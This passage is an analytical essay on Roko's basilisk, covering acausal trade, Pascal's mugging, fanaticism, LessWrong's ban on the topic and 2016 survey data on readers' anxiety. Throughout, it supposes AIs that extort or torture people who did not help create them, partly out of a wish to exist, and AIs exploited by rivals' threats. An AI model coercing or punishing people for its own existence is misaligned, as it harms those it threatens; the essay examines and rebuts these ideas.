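Critch, who has proved some of the theorems about programs like DUPOC, doubts that a deal with one particular AI is the right thing to think about. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he says he believes acausal trade involves no powerful information hazards (risks of harm from spreading information) that remain after careful reasoning.

Stories about acausal trade usually involve one civilization simulating another, which is simulating the first, and so on. Critch points out that this takes a great deal of computation and may never finish. Arguments take less, because an argument can refer to itself and still end, as the one about DUPOC does. He also thinks it is inefficient to deal with other minds one at a time. A civilization would do better to work out what a great many others would value, since all of them might then reward it. Civilizations could also agree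 on norms together and refuse some kinds of trade.

Critch expects these norms to include respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a country's border. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. A threat to torture people who keep their own money would violate such a norm.

Critch develops the idea in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, which starts from an example in the style of Thomas Schelling. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris during the day, but haven't said where or when and can't contact each other. Critch guesses that both will go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to. He then imagines all kinds of civilizations trying to give the same answer to the question "Is stealing good or bad?" There is a short argument for "bad", based on a complex society's need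 for stable expectations about who controls what, but it is hard to make any case for "good". Each civilization can see this and expect the others to see it, so they converge on "bad". The same argument seems to apply to extortion, though Critch doesn't use it as his example.

One reader found Critch's idea more frightening because, if a simple argument can replace a simulation, nobody needs a planet-sized brain. The April 2026 post likewise argues that if a simple understanding of other minds is enough for shared norms, it is enough for extortion. But Critch's arguments about norms start from conditions that almost any civilization would face, so nobody can use them to predict what one particular AI will want or whom it will punish. DUPOC's proof also takes less computation than a simulation, but it is still about a program whose code DUPOC has read.

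Readers raised several objections to the idea of shared norms. One, in the comments on *Acausal normalcy*, agreed that abstract reasoning would usually replace simulation but doubted that the norms would look much like human morality. For example, most civilizations might have some reason to hate logarithmic spirals, and humans would not know. The same commenter noted that powerful agents with little to fear from others have less reason to be nice to them. Humans might also not be advanced enough for the norms to protect them, or might have lost that protection by how they treat animals. Another commenter suspected that most of the minds involved would be AIs whose makers had failed to give them the intended goals.

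Critch partly agrees, since he doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he says in the later essay that a civilization can recognise a norm without following it. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect that advanced minds would disapprove of extortion, but doesn't guarantee that they would refrain from it. An AI that ignored the norms would still need a reason to punish people who couldn't have known what it would do.

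### When AI systems can predict each other

The knowledge objection depends on how little humans know, but advanced AI systems may know much more about each other. Wei Dai raised this in a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. But he is "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed", whether or not the AI has good goals, because the argument from human ignorance would no longer apply. He thinks fully understanding the problem requires answering philosophical questions that people probably won't answer soon without a superintelligence's help.

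The research on programs gives his worry some support. DUPOC is safe from exploitation because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* adapts it to situations where a program knows only the probability that it faces each possible opponent. The adapted program might cooperate if, say, there is a 90% chance that its opponent is one it can prove would cooperate. If it is actually facing one of the others, that opponent can exploit it by defecting. AI systems that knew a lot about each other, but not everything, might be exploited in a similar way.

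An AI that managed resources for people might then give some of those resources to a rival that threatened it, or waste them on threats of its own. The designers of such systems are responsible for preventing this, but the risk doesn't give anyone a reason to obey an AI they have only imagined.

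## Tiny probabilities and rival punishers

Someone may accept every objection so far and still not be certain that no AI will ever punish her. She may then make the simpler argument that, although the chance is very small, the punishment would be so terrible that she should help to be safe. She multiplies the small probability by an enormous harm, and the result still seems larger than what she would give up by helping. Because she considers the probability, her reasoning differs from probability neglect, the habit of reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is.

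### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is prudent to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. A believer gains eternity in heaven if God exists and loses only some worldly pleasures if not. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by Pascal's reckoning no finite loss can outweigh it.

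The philosopher Bostrom (2009) gets a similar result without infinity in *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a larger sum the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal replies that the larger promise is much harder to believe. The mugger then says he has magical powers and can give Pascal any finite number of happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has these powers and would keep whatever promise he made. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet, whose money is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days for the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

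Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007. In his version, the mugger threatens to simulate and kill a vast number of people unless he gets five dollars. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of ignoring blackmail works against threats like this but not against Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a reward. The basilisk involves a threat, so the policy removes most of the danger. The fallback argument depends on the remaining chance that an AI would punish people even though it gained nothing by doing so.

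| | Pascal's wager | Pascal's mugging | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | An infinite reward | An enormous but finite reward | An enormous but finite punishment |
| Who makes the offer or threat | Religious teachers, on God's behalf | A man in an alley | Nobody |
| The price | Belief and a religious life | A wallet | Help in creating the AI |
| Does paying make the powerful agent more likely to exist? | No | No | Yes |

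In all three cases, a person weighs a modest, certain sacrifice against a tiny chance of something enormous. Unlike the wager, the basilisk has finite stakes. An AI would need energy to carry out the eternal punishment that popular accounts mention. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a computer could run forever on a finite amount of energy if the universe had the right structure. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites work by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the universe doesn't. If the harm is finite, the size of the probability matters. If the punishment would be a billion times as bad as the sacrifice of helping, then helping in order to avoid it isn't worthwhile when its probability is below one in a billion.

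Bostrom's mugger also deals in finite stakes, but he has at least made an offer. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue, and at one point its mugger suggests that readers give their wallets to the next person they talk to, who might secretly be him, in exchange for an offer he hasn't mentioned. Few people would be tempted by this proposal, which is closer to the basilisk than Bostrom's story is.

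### Many gods and many muggers

Pascal considered a single god, who rewards believers. The many-gods objection is that other gods are possible too. One might prefer honest doubters and punish anyone who believed for the sake of a reward, and another might demand a different religion. If the calculation includes them, belief and disbelief each carry some chance of gaining an infinite reward and some chance of losing it, so the infinite reward is no longer enough to show that belief is the better choice.

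Hiller and Hasan give the mugger a similar answer. Their Pascal first puts the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss at less than one in *x* million, so his estimate falls as the promise grows, and no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day on average. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that whenever he promises *x* days, 2ˣ other people are silently promising the same. Pascal's expected gain then has no limit. He could pick probabilities that fall even faster, but he admits he would do so only to avoid paying.

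A stranger then points out that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal the same reward for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's own story, so the two possibilities cancel out. The stranger adds that a being with such powers would have little need for Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request for it is evidence that he lacks them. According to Hiller and Hasan, Yudkowsky denied in 2007 that this kind of answer solves the problem, though he had no satisfactory solution himself.

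Cancellation doesn't justify ignoring every small risk. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal thinks that a single car journey has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a smaller chance of making it better, so he counts the difference. Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a more plausible mugger, who appeals to research on existential risk and to realistic estimates of how slightly an everyday action might affect humanity's future. Answering him requires judging whether the action is more likely to help than to harm. This is easy for a telescope that searches for dangerous asteroids, because nobody thinks the search makes an impact more likely.

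### Working the sum

Someone frightened of the basilisk imagines an AI that punishes people who didn't help it, but she could as easily imagine one that punishes people for helping the basilisk. An AI might punish those who had helped a rival. One that valued caution might blame people who had hurried AI development. Another might punish anyone who had acted from fear, to make extortion fail in general, since it works only when people give in. There is no evidence that any of these AIs, including Roko's, will exist.

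Let *c* be the cost of helping and *H* the harm of being punished. Let *p*₁ be the probability of an AI that punishes people who didn't help, and *p*₂ the probability of one that punishes people who did. A person who helps pays *c* and is still exposed to the second AI, so her average loss is *c* + *p*₂*H*. A person who doesn't help loses *p*₁*H* on average. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if

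(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *H* > *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 1 and *H* is a billion.

| *p*₁ (punishes non-helpers) | *p*₂ (punishes helpers) | Average loss from helping | Average loss from not helping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 2 in a million | 2,001 | 3,000 | Help |
| 2.0005 in a million | 2 in a million | 2,001 | 2,000.5 | Don't help |
| 2 in a million | 2 in a million | 2,001 | 2,000 | Don't help |
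| 2 in a million | 3 in a million | 3,001 | 2,000 | Don't help |

Swapping the guesses in the first row turns a strong reason to help into a strong reason not to. An insurer can tell a risk of two in a million from one of three in a million only by studying records of a great many cases, and here there are no cases to study.

A worse punishment doesn't make the argument work. If *H* were a trillion times greater, *c* would hardly matter. The choice would then depend almost entirely on which of the two probabilities was larger, and nobody knows that.

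It would be wrong to conclude that the two probabilities are exactly equal. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) discusses the many-gods reply and says it would be "suspiciously convenient" if such possibilities cancelled exactly in every case. Barrett is right, and a slight imbalance would be enough to matter when the stakes are this high. But it gives someone a reason to help only if she can tell which probability is larger.

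The formula also leaves out the harm to other people. Helping to create the AI makes it more likely to exist and punish them, whereas handing over a wallet doesn't give the mugger magical powers. Suppose that helping reduces a woman's own chance of punishment by one in a million, and that the AI would punish a million others who hadn't helped. If her help makes the AI's creation more likely by more than one in a trillion, she causes them more expected suffering than she spares herself. If her help makes less difference, she harms them less, but the AI could also gain less by frightening her.

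### Would an AI want to exist?

Some people who fear the basilisk accept that threats from rival gods cancel out but deny that threats from rival AIs do. They say that nobody knows what a god would want, but almost any AI would want to exist because it couldn't otherwise pursue its goals. They conclude that many more possible AIs would side with the people who helped to create them than with the people who tried to prevent their creation. If they are right, *p*₁ is larger than *p*₂, and the fallback argument succeeds when *H* is large enough.

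This is the best reply to the cancellation argument, and it starts from the reasonable premise that an AI with almost any goal would have some reason to avoid being switched off. But its creation would already be in the past, and only an AI that followed one of the logical decision theories would treat that as something it could still influence.

Even then, wanting to exist is very different from punishing people who didn't help. Most people are glad to have been born, but they don't punish friends who advised their parents against having children. As far as anyone can tell, the AI would still do better to bluff than to carry out the threat.

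An AI would also want *itself* to exist, not AI in general. Suppose that ten different AIs are equally likely and that only one of them can become the singleton. Someone who helps one of them protects herself at best against that one, and slightly reduces the chances of the other nine. If wanting to exist gives an AI a motive to punish people who didn't help it, it also gives the AI a motive to punish those who helped its rivals. The reply therefore raises *p*₂ along with *p*₁.

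If she tried to please all ten by speeding up AI research as a whole, people might build a superintelligence in 2060 instead of 2070. The earlier AI would probably be a different one, so the people who hurried would have prevented the 2070 AI from existing.

Roko's AI is more famous than its rivals, which makes its demand easier to think of. A defender could argue that this sets it apart, much as the Eiffel Tower stands out to two people who need to meet in Paris. But its fame also gives AI developers a chance to prevent it, and some people who have heard of it have decided to refuse. The threats from rival punishers may not cancel out exactly, but we can't tell from an AI's wish to exist which ones outweigh the others.

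### Who would build it?

A person who is sure she would never help build such an AI may still worry that frightened strangers will, and that it would then punish her and spare them. For this to happen, many people would have to settle on the same project.

Suppose people can create the AI only if at least 1,000 of them help. If fewer do, the helpers lose *c* and gain nothing, because there is no AI to punish anyone. Each person therefore has a reason to help only if she expects enough others to help too. Everyone is better off if nobody helps, and this requires no agreement, because anyone who expects the others to stay out will stay out too.

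People would end up with an extorting AI only if they chose it over the other AIs they could build. People who could agree on a design could also agree to leave out a policy of torturing people. An AI that cured diseases or ran factories would be just as useful without that policy, and it would make fewer enemies.

The AI's makers might instead produce an extortionist by accident while trying to build something else. This is conceivable, and concerns about AI causing human extinction are often about accidents of this general kind. But if nobody could tell in advance which project would produce the extortionist, a frightened person wouldn't know which one to help.

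### Fanaticism

The fallback argument relies on what philosophers call fanaticism, the thesis that a tiny chance should determine our choices if the stakes are high enough. In Wilkinson's definition, for any guaranteed gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed gain. The basilisk argument needs the corresponding claim about harms, that people should accept a guaranteed loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible harm.

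Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an example he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly save one person from malaria, or she can fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Even if the chance of success were one in 10¹⁰⁰, the research would have the higher expected value. Wilkinson admits that this verdict offends his own intuition, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate is one in 100 as when it is one in a million.

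His main argument is that avoiding fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. This seems a good trade, so the person accepts, and the devil then offers another tenfold increase for another 0.1% reduction in the odds. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

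Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of risk has at least one of three unattractive implications. The first is that every trade is worth making, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The second is that some trade is not worth making, even though it offers an enormously larger reward for a tiny extra risk. The third is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

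They note that the same problem arises with suffering. Suppose someone faces a certain year of suffering, and the devil offers her ten years at a probability of 99.9% instead, then a hundred years at slightly lower odds, and so on. Each offer seems worse than the one before. If she accepts all these comparisons, she should choose a certain year of suffering over a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of something much longer. So "the chance is tiny" is a sensible first reaction to the basilisk, but not a complete answer.

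### The price of each way out

One way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that utility is bounded, which means there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close to the upper limit, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional happy years.

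Bounded utility also makes the value of an act depend on unrelated events. If the world already contains enough good lives to bring total utility near its limit, saving more people adds almost nothing, even if those existing lives are in distant galaxies. Wilkinson makes a similar objection about ancient Egypt, whose people no present choice can affect.

In Barrett's version, a man is almost certain that the world contains 10 billion people, but there is a one in 10¹⁸ chance that he is alone. He must choose between an option that adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives only if the world is large and one that adds a single happy life only if he is alone. If the value of 10 billion lives is close enough to the upper limit on utility, bounded utility favours the second option, even though it will almost certainly add nobody. Barrett, who rejects fanaticism, considers this worse than a fanatical verdict.

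A limit on how bad things can get seems even harder to accept, because it implies that once enough people are suffering, the suffering of one more hardly matters. It also might not defeat the fallback argument. If the worst possible outcome were a billion times as bad as the burden of helping, a difference of one in a million between *p*₁ and *p*₂ would still be a reason to help.

The other common response is to ignore very small probabilities, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. But every outcome has a tiny probability if described in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas therefore examine a version that ignores only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This version gives odd results near the cut-off. A chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

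Barrett prefers to ignore tiny probabilities that one's own choice will make an enormous difference. On this view, someone worried about the basilisk should ask how likely it is that helping would save her from torture. If that probability is below the cut-off, she can ignore it, however likely it is that some AI will torture people anyway. Barrett doesn't insist on this theory. He argues that some objections to moderate views apply only to the less plausible versions, and that the rest raise nearly the same problems for fanatics.

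The St Petersburg gamble is a problem for fanatics. It offers a one-half chance of winning 2 units of utility, a one-quarter chance of winning 4, a one-eighth chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A fanatic who holds a ticket for one such game and learns what it has won would rather swap the prize, whatever its size, for a ticket to a second game, even though, before the first game was played, she had no reason to prefer the second ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatical theories have this sort of problem even if they don't rank gambles by expected utility.

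*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a way to keep utility unbounded and still compare such gambles. It assigns the St Petersburg gamble an infinite value of a definite size, so that a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain. This requires giving up or rewriting continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Continuity is roughly the principle that a small enough chance of even an extreme outcome can be outweighed. The proposal makes infinite expectations easier to handle, but doesn't make enormous stakes count for less.

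Philosophers have not settled on any of these options. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. He thinks people must very often go by expected value in practice but have some freedom in sufficiently extreme cases. If he is right, a person who refuses to plan her life around a tiny chance of torture need not be making a mistake.

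In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that even someone who is unsure which view of risk is correct should still follow fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas had reached a similar result for people who handle uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility. But that method already lets enormous stakes outweigh small probabilities, so someone who doubts fanaticism has reason to doubt the method too. Beckstead and Thomas mention other methods that avoid the result.

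Even someone who accepts fanaticism would have no special reason to obey the basilisk. In Dyson's Wager, the research has no chance of doing harm, but helping Roko's AI might anger a rival. Fanaticism gives great weight to a tiny difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂, but it doesn't determine which is larger.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that, given some weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. The same goes for avoiding infinite harm. The basilisk's finite punishment would matter less to her than the eternal hell of any religion she couldn't completely rule out. She would face the many-gods problem of Pascal's wager and have to spend her life looking for tiny differences between the gods, which Barrett considers absurd.

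## The ban on discussing it and the evidence of harm

An idea can frighten people even if it is false. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk on LessWrong for about five years, partly to spare readers nightmares. The ban helped make the idea famous. The basilisk has badly frightened some people, but nobody knows how many.

### Two ways that knowing something can hurt

In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, Bostrom listed ways in which spreading true information can do harm. The harm can come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. It can also come from drawing attention to something that people could already have found out.

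Two other items on Bostrom's list fit the basilisk. One is the "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes someone a target, as a witness to a gangland murder might be. The other is a bad psychological reaction, such as distress at learning that one will probably develop an untreatable disease.

Roko claimed that people who know about the AI become targets of a real punisher. Whether believing his argument makes people miserable is a separate question, and evidence that it does is not evidence for the punisher. A false rumour that someone has poisoned a town's water may keep people awake for weeks, but the water is as safe as it was before.

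The word "basilisk" makes the two claims easy to confuse. In David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), a terrorist paints an image on a wall that instantly kills anyone who looks at it by forcing the brain to think something it can't think. The image kills people whatever they believe, whereas Roko's argument can frighten only people who find it at least slightly convincing, and it can't expose anyone to punishment by an AI that never exists.

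### The deletion

In his post, Roko considered the objection that nobody could take the threat seriously enough to act on it. He answered that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wanted to stay anonymous, had worried about it so much that they had "terrible nightmares".

Yudkowsky left an angry comment under the post. He called Roko an idiot and wrote, partly in capitals, that people must not think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to carry out their threats. He said he was banning the post both to spare people "horrible nightmares" and to avoid giving distant superintelligences that motive. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew enough to be at risk, and wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

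He then deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the subject. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Roko as later saying "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas."

Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. Roko thought he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture anyone who had it, and Yudkowsky was shocked that he promptly published it. It had never occurred to Yudkowsky that Roko might be right about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and he forgot that others might not see that Roko was wrong. He was afraid that some unknown variant of the argument might survive the objections to Roko's version. He thought no variant could benefit readers, so he saw no reason to keep the post, however implausible the argument was.

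Yudkowsky gave this account years later, when he had a reputation to repair, but his original comment partly supports it. In it he doubted that anybody knew enough to be in danger, which he is unlikely to have done if he was convinced that Roko was right. But he didn't say that Roko was wrong about CEV. He told puzzled readers that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Anyone who read only that could reasonably conclude that he thought the threat was real, and he has since admitted that he should have made his view clear.

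A LessWrong reader suggested in 2015 that Yudkowsky might have staged the outburst to attract visitors. Bensinger, who wrote the site's correction of the popular version of the story, thought this unlikely because successful secret plots are rare and angry, rushed people often make bad decisions. Another reader pointed out that the site carried no advertising and that the publicity had mostly made Yudkowsky look foolish.

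### How the ban spread the idea

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The passage described an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to censor it to protect people's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred what LessWrong's users believed from what Yudkowsky had written, without a survey or set of quotations. RationalWiki later gave the basilisk its own article, which was the main source on the subject for several years because LessWrong's users couldn't discuss it on their own site.

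The editor who started that article said he did so because worried LessWrong readers had been emailing him. They knew the idea was silly but couldn't stop thinking about it, and the ban left them nowhere on LessWrong to discuss it. He couldn't keep answering them one at a time, so he wrote something they could all read.

In July 2014, Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach understood that Yudkowsky had censored the idea because he thought the idea itself was dangerous, not because he expected the AI to exist. But Auerbach also wrote that "at least some" of LessWrong's members believed everything the threat depended on, which made it "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them. He repeated a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

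Bensinger complained that Slate and the other outlets gave no evidence of widespread belief in the basilisk apart from the ban. Most people who commented on Roko's post had rejected his argument, but Yudkowsky had deleted their comments along with the post, so journalists who knew about the ban could not easily see that the forum's members disagreed with the idea. The writer Gwern, a long-standing member, said that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, and he found it funny that people who had never met a believer were so confident about who believed it.

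The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk in the same year. In 2015, the singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video. Elon Musk made the same pun in 2018, which led to his relationship with Grimes and more articles.

This is often called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community, 1,590 people said where they had come across the argument. Roko's post was named by 323 of them and RationalWiki by 314. Another 222 had heard it by word of mouth, 171 had found it on Reddit, and 132 in a news article or *xkcd*. So about four in five had learned about it somewhere other than the post that Yudkowsky deleted. Some of them would have heard of it without the ban, but probably not from magazines, which were interested mainly in the ban.

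### Deleting or answering

The case for deletion starts from a principle that is reasonable in other settings. If information might hurt people and can't help them, a publisher can reject it without working out exactly how likely the harm is. A journal editor who receives instructions for making a virus more deadly should reject them even if they probably won't work. Yudkowsky compared posting a basilisk to what the villains do in Langford's story, and deleting it to cleaning the wall. He was also reluctant to publish a refutation, because explaining why an argument fails might help someone repair it.

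The comparison with a virus is weaker than it looks. Instructions for making a virus are dangerous because somebody might follow them, but Roko's post endangered readers mainly through their own fear, which a good answer can reduce. The ban made good answers harder to find. It also showed anxious readers that an expert on the subject was alarmed. One LessWrong commenter guessed that fewer than ten people who knew the argument believed it, but more avoided it just in case because of how Yudkowsky had reacted.

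Bensinger objected that if Roko's argument might be repairable, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and if it wasn't, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information. In a paper published the year after the deletion, Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because secrecy attracts attention. He wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response".

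As a hypothetical example, suppose 1% of the people who encounter the argument become seriously frightened. If 1,000 people would have read the post without a ban, leaving it up would have frightened ten of them. If the ban brought the argument to 100,000 people, it frightened 1,000. The ban would then have done less harm than leaving the post up only if it had somehow lowered the share of people frightened from 1% to below 0.01%.

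A user called Houshalter had a good reply to this kind of criticism. When censorship works, nobody hears about it, so the famous failures are poor evidence of how often it fails. He gave the example of Reddit's technology forum, where a program removed posts about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. The basilisk may be a rare failure among many quiet successes. But his example supports removing posts quietly, and Yudkowsky made a furious public comment when he removed Roko's.

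Explaining why the threat doesn't work doesn't always reassure people. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, written in 2023 by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, describes frightened newcomers who posted their worries, received explanations from other users, and came back with special cases that the explanations hadn't covered. Raemon concluded that no amount of explanation really satisfied them. The limits of refutation don't justify forbidding it, however. RationalWiki's editor said in 2014 that he had received no more emails since his article appeared. The people who used to write may have kept worrying, but they could now read his article.

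On balance, Yudkowsky could have defended removing the post in July 2010 if he had done it quietly and told Roko why in private. He had little time to think, and he knew of one person who was already having nightmares. The ban was much harder to justify once copies and summaries were easy to find elsewhere, and it stopped the people who understood the argument best from explaining what was wrong with it. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own account of the argument.

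### How many people were frightened?

Nobody has done a clinical study of people who fear the basilisk. The only evidence is anecdotes, the impressions of people who run websites, and one survey, all of which cover people who chose to come forward or were described by someone else.

The earliest case is the anonymous person with nightmares, whom Roko described second-hand to argue that the threat could motivate people. Yudkowsky took the report seriously, but nothing else about the person is public, including how long the nightmares lasted. Someone who worked at the Singularity Institute would also have been far more used to thinking about superintelligence than an ordinary reader.

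The anthropologist Beth Singler writes in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) that the thought experiment caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. Much of the uproar was about Yudkowsky's conduct as moderator, and it is hard to tell from the surviving comments how much of the distress was fear of an AI and how much was anger at him.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "nobody has actually been bitten" by the basilisk, meaning that nobody had given a future AI a reason to hurt them. That could be true even if the idea distressed many people.

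### The 2016 survey

LessWrong's users had surveyed themselves for years without asking about the basilisk. Before one earlier survey, a user argued for including a question. The user said that people elsewhere on the internet kept raising the subject, and that without figures the site couldn't show that most of its users disagreed with the ban. In 2016 the organisers added a whole section on the basilisk because they thought one or two questions would leave room for speculation.

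Of 2,077 people who answered the first question, 1,521 knew what the thought experiment was. A later question asked whether Roko's argument was correct:

| Is Roko's argument correct? | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

The 5% surprised the survey's analyst, who had expected no more than 1% or 2% and knew no one who would call the argument correct. Some of those answers can't mean much, since eight of the 75 had said earlier that they didn't know what the basilisk was. In most surveys a few people also give absurd answers by mistake or as a joke. The analyst regretted not including an absurd question, such as whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus, to measure how many did so here. Only about half of the 75 thought that arguments like Roko's were dangerous for reasons of decision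 theory, although that is the danger Roko described. Some believers may have skipped the questions out of embarrassment, but this probably didn't change the result much, because only eight people refused to answer the first question on the basilisk and then answered the one after the section.

About one in five had felt anxious about the basilisk at some time. Of 1,606 people, 142 said yes and another 189 said yes, but only because they worried about everything. The question covered any anxiety at all, even for a second, so a better guide is how long people had worried. The 1,518 answers, grouped here into fewer categories, were:

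| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week to three months | 19 | 1.3% |
| Nine months or longer | 6 | 0.4% |

Of the 804 people who had worried, 88% did so for no more than an hour. The other 93 worried for a day or more, 13 of them for a month or more. The analyst gave the first figure as 93.8% because the calculation mistakenly included the 714 people who hadn't worried at all. The answers are also slightly inconsistent, since 804 people reported some period of worry but only 331 reported any anxiety. Presumably many of them didn't count a minute's unease as anxiety.

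For most people, the worry passed. When asked in the survey whether they were worrying about the basilisk right then, 29 of 1,611 people said yes and 60 said they worried about everything. The rest said no, even though they had just read a page of questions about fearing it.

The survey also partly addresses the remark about autism. Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the difference was much greater for people with anxiety disorders and greatest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition that involves intrusive thoughts and repeated attempts to relieve them. Respondents reported their own diagnoses. The pattern doesn't show that the basilisk caused anyone's disorder. It would also appear if people who already had an anxiety disorder were more easily frightened by many kinds of ideas.

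Some critics had accused the Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, of profiting from fear of the basilisk. People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, and so were people who had ever worried about it. But the believers had given only $6,601, roughly 5% of the total, which matches their share of the respondents. The most common donation among the worriers was $10. Roko's AI was supposed to punish anyone who gave less than all their disposable income, so these donors were not behaving as if they expected such an AI. The analyst's explanation was that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to be capable of worrying about the basilisk. That seems right, though a single false report of a large donation could have distorted the figures.

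None of these percentages can be applied to the public, or even to LessWrong in 2010. The post *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* was an open invitation to take part, so the respondents chose themselves. The organisers also advertised the survey to the "diaspora" of people who had moved to other blogs. Of those asked about their reading, 13% regularly read LessWrong and 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex. Anyone the basilisk had frightened away from these sites was unlikely to see the survey, and someone who had worried for years may have been especially keen to answer it.

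A survey like this can still show that some people worry about the basilisk for months or years. At least a few say they have, and there is no good reason to disbelieve all of them. The survey also shows that lasting fear was uncommon even among people who knew the argument well, unless many of the worst affected did not take part.

### Reports from people who hear about the fear

Raemon's 2023 post gives the best indication that the fear has continued. He wrote that about once a month LessWrong's moderators saw a new user who was worried about the basilisk or another form of acausal extortion. He didn't say how many new users there were altogether, and the moderators see only the people who write to the site, so they would miss anyone who worries alone or asks about it elsewhere.

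Raemon also says he knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously, and that they are relaxed about it, don't worry about extortion and get on with their lives. They are not a random sample, but if understanding the subject made it frightening, they should be the most frightened.

He admits that he hasn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, so his advice is guesswork, though sensible. He suggests exercise, sleep, time with friends, and talking the matter through with one friend in one or two conversations, preferably face to face. He recommends a therapist, or a psychiatrist if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive. His offhand guess is that depression or anxiety that needs treatment plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last longer than a month. Recoveries may be more common than his experience suggests, because people who recover have little reason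 to return to a forum and report it.

A few people have also told Critch, who expects advanced minds to share norms such as respect for boundaries, that thinking about acausal trade had been a mental health hazard for people they knew. This evidence reaches his readers third-hand, it concerns acausal trade in general, and he gives no details of any case. He blames the way people usually present the subject, with too much attention to the worst bargains imaginable and too little to ordinary ones. His explanation fits the contrast with Raemon's hundred acquaintances, though nobody has tested it.

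### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

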